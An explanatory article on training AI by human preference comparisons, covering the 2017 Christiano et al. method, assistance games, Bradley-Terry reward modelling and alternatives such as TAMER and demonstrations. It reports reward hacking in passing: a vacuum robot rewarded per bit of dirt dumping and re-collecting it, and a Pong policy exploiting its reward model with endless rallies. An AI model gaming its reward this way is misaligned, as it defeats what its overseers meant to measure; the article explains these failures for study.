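# Teaching AI by preferences alone: why it scales and what information it gives up

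## What does it mean to let a person teach a machine only by stating preferences?

Learning from human preferences trains a machine by having a person compare two examples of its behaviour and say which is better. The machine uses many such answers to estimate what the person wants, then practises until its behaviour scores well on that estimate. Most later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. The idea later became a standard step in training chatbots, under the broader name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

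Teaching by preferences is meant for the many tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot define with a formula. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define "clean" or "scrambled" in terms of what the robot's sensors register, and a slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad results. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case about a robot vacuum cleaner. If the programmer rewards the robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, its best strategy is to dump the dirt back out and pick it up again repeatedly.

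### A robot that has to learn a backflip

One task in the 2017 work was to make Hopper, a simulated robot that researchers often use for tests, do a backflip. The documentation of Gymnasium, a software library of simulated test worlds, describes Hopper as a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. The simulation advances in short steps. At each step the machine receives an observation, a list of 11 numbers about the body's position and motion, and sends back an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the three joints. The simulated world is called the environment.

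The machine's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in 11 numbers and outputs three. Following the policy for a while produces a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory shown as video.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. A reward function R gives each step a number for how good it is, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring in a larger total. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the aim is a policy π that maximises

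J(π) = E[ Σₕ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ) ],

the expected sum of rewards over the states s and actions a of a trajectory. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

All of this assumes that somebody has written R. That is easy enough for hopping to the right, since the programmer can reward forward speed. People can also write a reward for a backflip, but slowly and not very well. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the reward function that its researchers wrote by hand in two hours. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the height of the body and, more weakly, with the work done at the joints and the backward drift. The resulting robot does flip, but the researchers judged it a lot less elegant than the one that learned from comparisons, which needed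 under an hour of a person's time.

### Showing, correcting, comparing

Suppose a person knows a good backflip when they see one. How could they get this across?

They could demonstrate the task by performing it themselves. With Hopper, this means working its joints. The 1.5-second clips in the 2017 robot experiments covered between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task, so the person would have to set torques ten to forty times a second for a body with one leg and no arms. Christiano and colleagues say demonstrations fail for robots with many joints and inhuman bodies. Even Hopper, which has only three joints, seems hard to steer by hand.

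The person could make a correction, which changes what the machine is doing. They might pause the simulation halfway through a flip, fold the leg closer to the torso and let the robot continue.

Or the person could compare two clips. In one, Hopper tips over backwards and crashes, and in the other it bounces on the spot. The person says the crash is closer to a backflip.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these on a common footing. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, the choice set, and assume that the person tends to pick options with high reward but sometimes errs. What differs is the set:

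- For a comparison, the choice set is {ξ₁, ξ₂}, the two trajectories that the person has just seen.
- For a demonstration, it is Ξ, every trajectory that the person could have performed.
- For a correction, it is every displacement Δq of the robot's body that the person could have made at that moment.

The machine has to convert a displacement into a trajectory before it can infer anything about reward. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, it takes the trajectory it was following, keeps the start and end fixed, and smoothly bends the rest to pass through the corrected point.

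When a person demonstrates a task or corrects the machine, the machine has to assume what options the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward. A comparison does not carry this risk, because the machine's designers present the two options.

### A game in which both sides can act

A year before the preference paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed a much roomier picture of how a person might convey a goal. In their assistance game a person (H) and a robot (R) act in the same environment for the same reward, which only the person knows. These are its elements, with the backflip as illustration:

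- S is the set of world states. A state s records where every part of the robot is and how fast it is moving, along with anything else that matters in the surroundings.
- Aᴴ is the set of the person's actions, such as taking hold of the leg, performing a flip, speaking or doing nothing.
- Aᴿ is the set of the robot's actions, here the joint torques.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each next state s′ from the present state and the actions of both players.
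- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One value θ might stand for "a backflip that ends upright" and another for "the highest possible hop". Only the person observes θ, and it stays fixed throughout the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the payoff at each step, one number that counts for both players alike.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution from which the game takes its first state and its θ. Both players know this distribution, so the robot starts with some idea of what people tend to want.
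- γ is the discount factor, as before.

At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, and see the other's action. The payoff then counts for both, and T determines the next state. Hadfield-Menell added in an interview with Filan (2021) that only the person sees the rewards. If the robot saw them too, it could work out θ from its own payoffs and would need the person much less.

The shared payoff gives both players a reason to communicate. The robot needs to learn about θ to do well, and the person gains from helping it, so teaching needs no separate incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee. A person who just makes a cup efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher. The person should instead explain the steps, and show the robot where the backup supplies are and what to do about a pot left too long on the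 heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance, "even if the first results are undrinkable".

Researchers use the terms "assistance game" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL) in different ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named their game CIRL after inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function by watching someone act. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two terms as names for one framework. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is, strictly speaking, the simplest case of a wider class, which can include several people or goals that change. The terms are interchangeable when there is one person, one robot and a fixed goal.

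### What the restriction removes

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of this game in which the human is "only allowed to interact with this game by stating their preferences". They say this briefly in their discussion of related work, without formulas. In the game's notation, the restriction amounts to two changes.

The first is to the person's action set. When a pair of clips (σ¹, σ²) is on the screen, the set contains four answers:

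Aᴴ = {σ¹ is better, σ² is better, they are equally good, I cannot compare them}.

The person can teach the machine only when a pair is on the screen. The 2017 system learned from only three of the four possible answers, because it left every "cannot compare" out of its database.

The other change is to the transition rule, from which the person disappears:

T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) = T(s′ | s, aᴿ).

A person's answers affect the simulated world only through what the robot does later. The payoff likewise depends only on what the robot observes and does. The answers train the reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict what the person wants, and the reward model's scores then change the robot's policy.

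Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) give an example of the richer game in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too tall. The person broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the other extra blocks. The person's one action fixed part of the wall and also gave the assistant information about θ. Someone limited to comparisons could only have said, when shown two clips, that the lower wall looked better.

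The restriction also shifts the initiative from the person to the system. In the assistance game, the person can act at any step and bring up whatever seems important. In the 2017 method, the system picks the pairs from recordings of the robot's behaviour and favours those for which several copies of the reward model give differing predictions. A person who cares about an upright landing cannot express that preference until the system shows a pair in which only one robot lands upright. The written instructions limited the paid raters further by telling them to judge only events they saw in the clip.

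The feedback channel is the set of things a person may say or do to inform the machine. A preference-only channel allows only comparisons. A rater is a person who judges behaviour without acting in the environment.

### Two claims, and three restrictions that travel together

Teaching a machine only by preferences is said to scale well but lose information, and both claims need testing. A machine may need thousands of hours of practice, more than any person can supervise. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of the machine's interactions with its environment. Kaufmann and colleagues regard it as key to practicality that the person need not be present continuously and that the machine need not wait for an answer. They also write that comparisons convey relatively little per answer, and that feedback from passive watching is often less dense than feedback a person actively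 produces. Both claims can be true, so the questions are how large each effect is and whether a less restricted form of teaching would scale nearly as well while losing less information.

It is harder to test them than it looks, because "only preferences" bundles together three restrictions:

- Evaluating instead of acting: the person judges behaviour and produces none.
- Comparing instead of scoring: the person ranks two clips against each other and gives neither a mark of its own.
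- Staying outside the environment: nothing the person does changes the state of the world in which the machine is acting.

Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by "involvement", meaning whether the person observes behaviour, generates it or shares control with the machine, and separately by "arity", meaning how many pieces of behaviour a single judgement covers. Whether the person is inside the environment is a third question, and ordinary cases show that all three can vary independently.

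| What the person does | Acts or evaluates | Compares or scores | Inside or outside the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two recorded backflips | Evaluates | Compares | Outside |
| Gives one recorded backflip a mark out of ten | Evaluates | Scores | Outside |
| Steers a separate copy of the robot through a flip and sends in the recording | Acts | Neither | Outside |
| Folds the robot's leg in during a flip | Acts | Neither | Inside |
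| Chooses between two routes that a household robot proposes, whereupon it takes the chosen one | Evaluates | Compares | Inside |

Only the top row describes the 2017 method, and an argument for one of the method's features need not support the others. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because people found it much easier to give comparisons consistently. That is a reason to use comparisons if people are going to evaluate, but it has no bearing on whether they should also be allowed to demonstrate or correct. Raters can work from anywhere because they stay outside the environment, and the same freedom extends to people who give marks out of ten or record demonstrations on a copy of the simulator.

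Someone who can do a task may still teach it only by stating preferences, as happened in the Atari experiments. Before rating any clips, the contractors had to play a copy of the game themselves for five minutes to get a sense of how it worked, but the machine received none of their play.

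## How does a machine learn a task from someone who only compares video clips?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step of a trajectory, but a rater supplies only one click per pair of clips. The reward model, written r̂ because it estimates the true reward function r, supplies these numbers by taking in an observation and an action and outputting a score. Both the reward model and the policy start with random weights, so at first the robot flails and the reward model's scores mean nothing, but the two networks then improve together.

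### Three processes that run side by side

Christiano and colleagues run three processes in parallel:

- The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the score that r̂ currently gives.
- A selection program cuts pairs of clips out of the latest trajectories and sends them to a rater, whose answers go into a database.
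- A fitting program adjusts r̂ to agree with the answers collected so far, and the policy carries on training with the updated scores.

The robot keeps practising on its current scores while the rater compares a pair of clips or takes a break, and the scores change whenever new answers arrive. The researchers therefore chose policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly and had already worked with changing rewards. They kept the algorithms' usual settings, except that in the robot tasks they tuned a bonus for trying varied actions, because a robot that settles into a habit too early will not adapt when the scores change.

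The system asks the rater for comparisons less often as training goes on. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons showed the untrained policy flailing. After that, the rate of requests fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps so far, so it had halved after two million steps. The reward model needs enough answers early on to be decent, but some must be saved for behaviour that appears only later. The exact schedule may not matter much, since *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning with simulated raters, found that a falling rate was not much better than an even one in most environments.

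As an extra precaution on Atari, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of random play and made 200 passes over them to fit r̂ before the policy started to learn. Otherwise the policy might have settled irreversibly into bad play by optimizing for the scores of an untrained network.

### From a click to a score

Each entry in the database is a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips and μ is a pair of numbers that records the rater's answer. μ is (1, 0) if the rater prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if the rater prefers the second, and (½, ½) for a tie.

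To fit r̂ to these entries, the method needs a rule that links scores to answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The reward model's scores over a clip are added up, and the probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σₜ r̂(oₜ¹, aₜ¹)) / [ exp(Σₜ r̂(oₜ¹, aₜ¹)) + exp(Σₜ r̂(oₜ², aₜ²)) ].

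Here oₜ¹ and aₜ¹ are the observation and action at step t of clip 1, and the symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, each clip has a one-half chance of being preferred, and as the difference grows, the probability of preferring the clip with the larger sum approaches 1. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

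The fitting program then chooses r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the answer that the rater actually gave:

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹] ],

where the outer sum runs over all entries in the database.

Take the two Hopper clips from before, with invented scores. In clip 1 the robot tips over backwards and crashes, and r̂ gives it a total of 0.5. In clip 2 the robot bounces on the spot, for a total of 1.5. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the crash is

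e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.5) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

The rater wants a backflip and picks the crash clip over the bounce clip. This choice is recorded as μ = (1, 0), so the loss on this entry is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Suppose the fitting program now changes the weights of r̂ so that the total predicted reward is 1.4 for the crash and 0.6 for the bounce. The predicted probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.37. From then on, the policy gets more reward for tipping over backwards than for bouncing.

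The rater's answer does not show which moment of the crash led to the choice. Because the formula adds up the scores of the steps, one comparison pushes the score of every step in the chosen clip up and the score of every step in the other clip down, all equally. The reward model can identify backward rotation as what matters only after many comparisons in which rotation correlates with winning while other features vary. Adding up the scores also assumes that the rater doesn't care whether something good happens at the start or the end of a clip.

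The predictions depend only on the difference between the two clips' scores, so adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change them when the clips are equally long. Because the answers can't determine a zero point for the scores, the researchers shift and rescale the output of r̂ to have an average of zero and a constant spread before the policy trains on it.

### Careless answers and useful pairs

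People sometimes press the wrong key, but the plain Bradley-Terry formula implies that they almost never err when one clip is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers fall on each clip, so the adjusted probability is 0.9 × P̂ + 0.05, where P̂ is the probability from the plain formula.

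The adjustment hardly affects close calls. In the Hopper example, it moves the first prediction from 0.27 to 0.29. It matters more if one clip leads by 10 points and the rater picks the other by mistake. Under the plain formula, that answer has a probability of about 0.00005 and adds 10 to the loss, as much as many ordinary answers combined, so the fitting program would distort r̂ to fit it. With the adjustment, the probability cannot fall below 0.05, and the mistake adds only about 3 to the loss.

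*B-Pref* tested a reimplementation of the 2017 method and PEBBLE, a more efficient successor, using simulated raters with various human failings. Both methods worked fairly well when raters declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly when raters gave wrong answers.

The system also has to choose which pairs to show the rater. It trains three reward models, each on its own random draw of the database, with some entries repeated and others missing. Their predictions therefore tend to differ more where the database has few answers. The system draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, has each model predict the rater's answer, and keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most. The policy trains on the average of the three models' rewards.

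Suppose the three models estimate the chance that clip 1 wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The program will probably show the rater that pair, because the answer must count against at least one of the models. If all three estimates are 0.5, the program skips the pair. The clips may be equally good, in which case the rater's answer would add little information.

The 2017 paper calls choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally, the system would ask about the pairs whose answers it expected to improve its later behaviour most. In some of the paper's tests, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. *B-Pref* later found it clearly better than random choice with PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot, even though random choice yielded more pairs with a clear winner. The benefit evidently depends on the task and the rest of the system.

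### Simulated robots

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the machine and used only to measure the result. They also had to remove some less obvious hints. Episodes in several robot tasks normally end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters. The researchers let the episodes continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward, so the machine had to learn from the rater not to fall. They also dropped the usual penalty for large joint torques, which a rater cannot see.

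The raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips. For Hopper, the researchers instructed them to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. The contractors were therefore applying a goal the researchers had already put into words, rather than their own tastes, and the experiment tested whether a machine could learn that goal from a few hundred comparisons.

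The contractors compared 700 pairs of clips for each of the eight robot tasks, which takes less than an hour per task at their usual pace. The researchers measured the results against ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and against training with a simulated rater, a program that answered 350, 700 or 1,400 questions by always picking the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, possibly because the learned scores were also high for behaviour that usually leads to reward a little later. Depending on the task, answers from people ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, however, answers from people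 worked better than simulated ones. People had been told to favour a robot that was standing upright, and this guided training better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five, so luck could account for some of the differences. One of the researchers rated the clips for two of the eight tasks because time was short. The hidden reward functions were also simple formulas of positions and speeds, and the paper acknowledges that a less flexible reward model could have learned them.

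### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. The reward model had to work from the images on the screen, and the researchers covered the score with a black rectangle so that the machine could not read its reward there. Contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips per game. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, so the contractors saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps that the machine played, or 0.55%.

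Results varied by game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the simulated rater trained the machine to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Qbert, the simulated rater eventually got the machine near that level, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the machine improved substantially but never caught up. Human answers worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why human answers sometimes did worse: mistakes, contractors who judged by different standards within one run, and an uneven pace of work that bunched too many answers around a few stages of training.

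The clearest failure was Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. With human raters, the machine never learned to clear the first level. It did learn from simulated answers, so the problem was probably that people had trouble judging the clips, and the paper suggests that short clips of Qbert are confusing. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the project (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), lists Breakout as well as Qbert among the games where the system "failed to work at all".

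In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the machine played better when it learned from human raters than the same learning algorithm did with the official reward. That reward comes from overtaking cars, and a machine that steers at random hardly ever overtakes one, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The simulated rater had the same problem because it followed the official reward. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the machine could learn from its attempts before it managed to overtake.

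### New behaviours and the bill

A method that only recovers known reward functions would be of little use. The researchers therefore also tried goals for which none existed:

- Hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
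- A driver in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for a substantial part of each game but got confused when the background changed.

According to OpenAI, the robot built up about 70 hours of practice during the hour it took to learn the backflip, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. The researchers rated the clips for all three behaviours themselves. They knew exactly what they wanted and how the system worked, so the result does not show that a stranger with two sentences of instructions could have taught the backflip equally fast. These behaviours also have no hidden reward to measure them against, so readers can judge them only from the videos.

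Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost of an Atari run. Five thousand answers took about five hours, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Because computing already cost nearly as much as labour, they concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. The estimate leaves out the time spent writing instructions, organising contractors and building the website that served the clips. It also assumes that anyone can do the rating. If a task needed experts, labour would make up a much larger share of the cost.

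In their own account of the work, Leike and the paper's two other DeepMind authors write that a person may have to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number must fall before the method suits real-world problems.

### Comparisons or scores, clips or single frames

The researchers also changed one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed. These tests used 700 answers from the simulated rater for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

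In one variant, the simulated rater reported each clip's exact total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total. An exact total contains more information than a comparison, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to how widely the rewards varied in size. The reward model was fitted by squared error, so a 10% error on a total of 1,000 counted ten thousand times as much as a 10% error on a total of 10. Comparisons avoid most of this problem. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

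This is evidence about fitting a network and has little bearing on how people judge clips. Asking people for marks out of ten would largely remove the problem of size, because the scale is fixed, but their marks may drift from one hour to the next. The researchers gave no figures for how much more consistent people were when comparing clips.

Another variant, tried only on the robot tasks, showed raters single frames instead of clips and did much worse with the same number of answers. Longer clips helped more per answer but less per frame, so the researchers used the raters' time to choose a length in between. People needed a moment to understand what was happening however short the clip was, and the time per answer grew in proportion to clip length only beyond a certain point. The researchers picked roughly the shortest length at which it did. According to the conference version of the paper,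 clips shorter than one to two seconds saved raters hardly any time in early experiments.

### The rally that never ends

One variant collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

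Early in training, a policy playing Pong misses most balls and rarely scores, so the first comparisons probably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. A reward model fitted to them captures only part of the goal. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged and trains on whatever scores the model gives there. If the model overestimates the value of an unfamiliar situation, the policy learns to seek that situation out. Leike and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

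If raters compared new clips during training, one would soon see an endless rally next to a winning shot and pick the shot. Raters can therefore work at their own pace, but they need to keep comparing clips after the machine has started to improve.

Preference-based training has since reached real robots. *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 human comparisons to train a drone in simulation, and the drone then flew acrobatic loops in the real world. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of comparisons to 49 by having a language model write reward functions as code and revise them after people picked the best and worst videos. Other systems no longer use human comparisons. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated four-legged robots purely on a language model's judgements, and this worked as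 well as or better than using rewards designed by experts.

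## How much of the gain in scale comes from the restriction to preferences?

In one of the 2017 Atari runs, the machine played the equivalent of about 940 hours of video, and people spent about five hours judging it. They gave nothing but comparisons, so it is tempting to credit comparisons with the saving. But the saving has several sources, and other kinds of feedback offer most of them too:

| What helps teaching to scale | Comparing recorded clips | Marking recorded clips | Recording demonstrations | Scoring live |
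|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person can be anywhere | Yes | Yes | Only with a simulator or remote controls | Only with a live video link |
| The person need not watch the machine run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The person need not be able to do the task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers from different people fit together | Fairly well | Less well | Yes, if all are competent | Less well |
| A reward model can stand in for the person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

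### The reward model saves the most

Christiano and colleagues estimate that training a separate reward model reduces the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. The factor depends on what one counts. In an Atari run, the contractors saw about one step in 180 but gave only one answer for every 9,000 steps.

This saving does not depend on comparisons, because a reward model can also learn from scores. The 2017 researchers trained one this way by having the simulated rater report exact totals.

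*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses "reward modeling" to mean learning a reward function from human feedback, whether that feedback consists of comparisons, demonstrations or examples of the desired end state. The term includes inverse reinforcement learning, which works from demonstrations.

Scores that people give while watching the machine live can also train a reward model. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from GUIDE, an earlier system in which 50 people watched a machine learn three games and rated it continuously between −1 and 1. They stopped after five or ten minutes, depending on the game. A model fitted to their ratings then guided the training for another 15 to 50 minutes.

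### Watching live or judging later

Before 2017, people who taught machines by evaluation usually had to watch them learn. The best-known method is TAMER (2009), short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". A trainer watches the machine act and signals approval or disapproval. People react with a delay, so TAMER includes a credit assigner, which *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes as a module that spreads each signal over the preceding time steps. TAMER then fits a function Ĥ to the signals H by minimising

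Σₜ [ Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ) − H(sₜ, aₜ) ]²,

and in each new state the machine takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

A later method, COACH, assumes that the same kind of signal shows how much better or worse an action is than what the machine usually does, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A trainer might praise a small improvement at first and stop once it has become a habit. Under COACH's assumption, this silence means that the action is no longer better than usual, whereas TAMER would treat it as a sign that the action was no longer good.

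With COACH, the machine learns only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of experience to learn well. TAMER learns a function that can predict the trainer's signals, but its developers had tried it on much simpler tasks that a machine can learn quickly.

Live training can work well when the task is short. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching a machine to play Atari Bowling, after 10 minutes of practice at giving feedback. All nine machines matched or beat their trainer's average score. But experimenters supervised the trainers at a laboratory computer, and each trainer could teach only one machine at a time.

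These trainers had to stay at the screen because they were judging live. If the system had recorded the play and asked for marks out of ten later, they could have worked as freely as the 2017 contractors. The contractors had some constraints too, because they had to keep supplying new comparisons as the machine improved. Zhang and colleagues list the 2017 method, along with Deep TAMER, among those that need a person to be available during learning. Unlike a live trainer, though, a rater can answer a few minutes late.

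Demonstrations can be even more flexible in timing, since people can finish them before training starts. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people doing everyday tasks. Much of this came from existing collections, so the demonstrators didn't need to know their work would help train a model to evaluate robot behaviour.

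Demonstrations are harder to collect remotely, because a demonstrator needs a robot or a simulator and some way to control it, while a rater needs only a video player. A machine that copies demonstrations also makes small errors that lead it into situations no demonstrator visited, where it makes larger errors. A standard remedy, DAgger, collects new demonstrations for the situations the machine reaches, so demonstrators have to come back during training, much as raters do.

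### Recognising what one cannot do

Raters don't need to be able to perform the task, which matters most for robots with bodies unlike a human's. Zhang and colleagues compare raters to sports coaches, who often can't perform at their athletes' level but can still give useful feedback.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds that even people who can give demonstrations often give poor ones, because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints, and human attention and planning are limited. Bıyık tested learning from comparisons on several kinds of machine, including lower-body exoskeletons, which support or move the wearer's legs. A person who cannot walk cannot demonstrate the gait they would like, but they can say which of two gaits feels better. Comparisons remove the need for skill here, but the person cannot give them remotely because they have to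 be wearing the exoskeleton.

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier for people than producing the behaviour that leads to it. Evaluation may take less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They support this assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route by following it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

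The analogy is imperfect because checking the route gives a definite answer, whereas a rater comparing two short clips forms an impression that can be wrong.

Leike and colleagues also argue that evaluation spares users the problem of credit assignment, working out which past actions caused an outcome. After a game of Go, for example, it is hard to tell which moves won it. If users judge only the outcome, the reinforcement learning algorithm has to find the moves that lead there, and it may find better ones than the users know. Users who give demonstrations or score single actions live have to assign credit themselves. They accept that a trainer using TAMER or COACH could teach a backflip without being able to do one, but the trainer would have to recognise which movements help while the flip is still under way.

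People can therefore teach a flip by evaluating attempts, without being able to perform one themselves. They also don't need to know how a flip works, but only if they can judge outcomes instead of single actions. This is true whether they compare two outcomes or score each one.

The 2017 clips only partly met this condition. A clip of 1.7 seconds from a long game rarely shows the outcome, so the rater has to guess whether the play will lead to something good. The raters who favoured progress towards passing a car in Enduro were doing some of the credit assignment themselves. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories, which leaves less to guess but takes longer per comparison. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

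There are also tasks for which evaluation isn't easier. If the machine's whole output is a yes or a no, the user has to work out the right answer in order to judge it, and might as well have given it. Leike and colleagues point out that the advantage returns if the user also wants an explanation, since people usually find it easier to check an explanation than to write one. They list other outcomes that are hard for people to judge at all:

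- Some are too technical, such as machine code.
- Some are too complex, such as a company's computer network or a folded protein.
- Some take too long to appear, such as the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

One proposal for tasks that people find hard to evaluate is to train assistants that help with the evaluation. If a machine writes a novel, for instance, one assistant could summarise the plot and another could check the grammar, and people would train each assistant by evaluating its simpler work. The proposal leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up. It works with any kind of evaluation, so it gives no reason to prefer comparisons to marks.

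### Combining the answers of many people

Comparisons do have an advantage of their own when many people rate. Suppose that everyone agrees on the reward r but uses the marking scale differently, so that person i gives a clip σ the mark

mᵢ(σ) = aᵢ r(σ) + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0.

A generous marker has a high bᵢ, and someone who likes extreme marks has a high aᵢ. If a system pools the marks, it may mistake a generous marker's dull clip for a good one. But if person i marks two clips, then

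mᵢ(σ¹) − mᵢ(σ²) = aᵢ [ r(σ¹) − r(σ²) ],

so bᵢ disappears, and aᵢ cannot change which clip comes out ahead. The same holds for one person whose standards change during the day, as long as they look at both clips at about the same time.

Ji and Chen found signs of this problem in the GUIDE data, where the same person often gave very different scores to similar pieces of play. They suggest that people reward a machine for trying things out early on and later expect results. Ji and Chen therefore turned every run of ten consecutive scores, which covered five seconds, into 45 comparisons. They recorded a tie if two scores differed by less than 5% of the full range.

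They then looked at how well the machines played after the people had left. With data from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the converted comparisons led to better play than the raw scores in all three games. With data from all 50 people, the comparisons led to slightly worse play than the raw scores in a treasure-hunting game. Converting scores into comparisons does not solve the problem of careless or inconsistent raters.

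Ji and Chen got the best results by fitting a separate reward model to each person's data and having all 50 models vote on each pair. In the two harder games, voting beat rewards that experts had designed, while pooling everyone's data in a single model did worse than voting. Comparisons remove differences in how people use a rating scale, but not differences in what people want or how closely they pay attention.

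All the comparisons in this study came from scores, so nobody compared two clips directly. The results are good evidence that scores drift, and they show that a system can correct much of the drift afterwards. An organisation that already collects scores might get part of the benefit of comparisons without asking people anything new.

### A person who is easy to model

The restriction also makes the mathematics much easier. Learning from someone requires a model of how their behaviour depends on what they want. For a rater who compares recordings, the Bradley-Terry formula is an adequate model, and it stays the same throughout training.

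A person who acts in the environment is harder to model, because their actions depend on what they expect the robot to do. Someone who opens the cupboard with the backup coffee may need coffee or may be showing the robot where it is. To tell which, the robot has to model what the person thinks it already knows. The person's best action also depends on how the robot will interpret it. Solving an assistance game therefore means finding strategies for the person and the robot together, which can take a lot of computation.

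Leike and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A solution to the game includes a strategy for the person, and designers can't prescribe how users behave. In theory, an efficient solution could have the person encode the reward parameters in their first few actions. But anyone who could do that would know their reward function exactly and could have programmed it into the machine.

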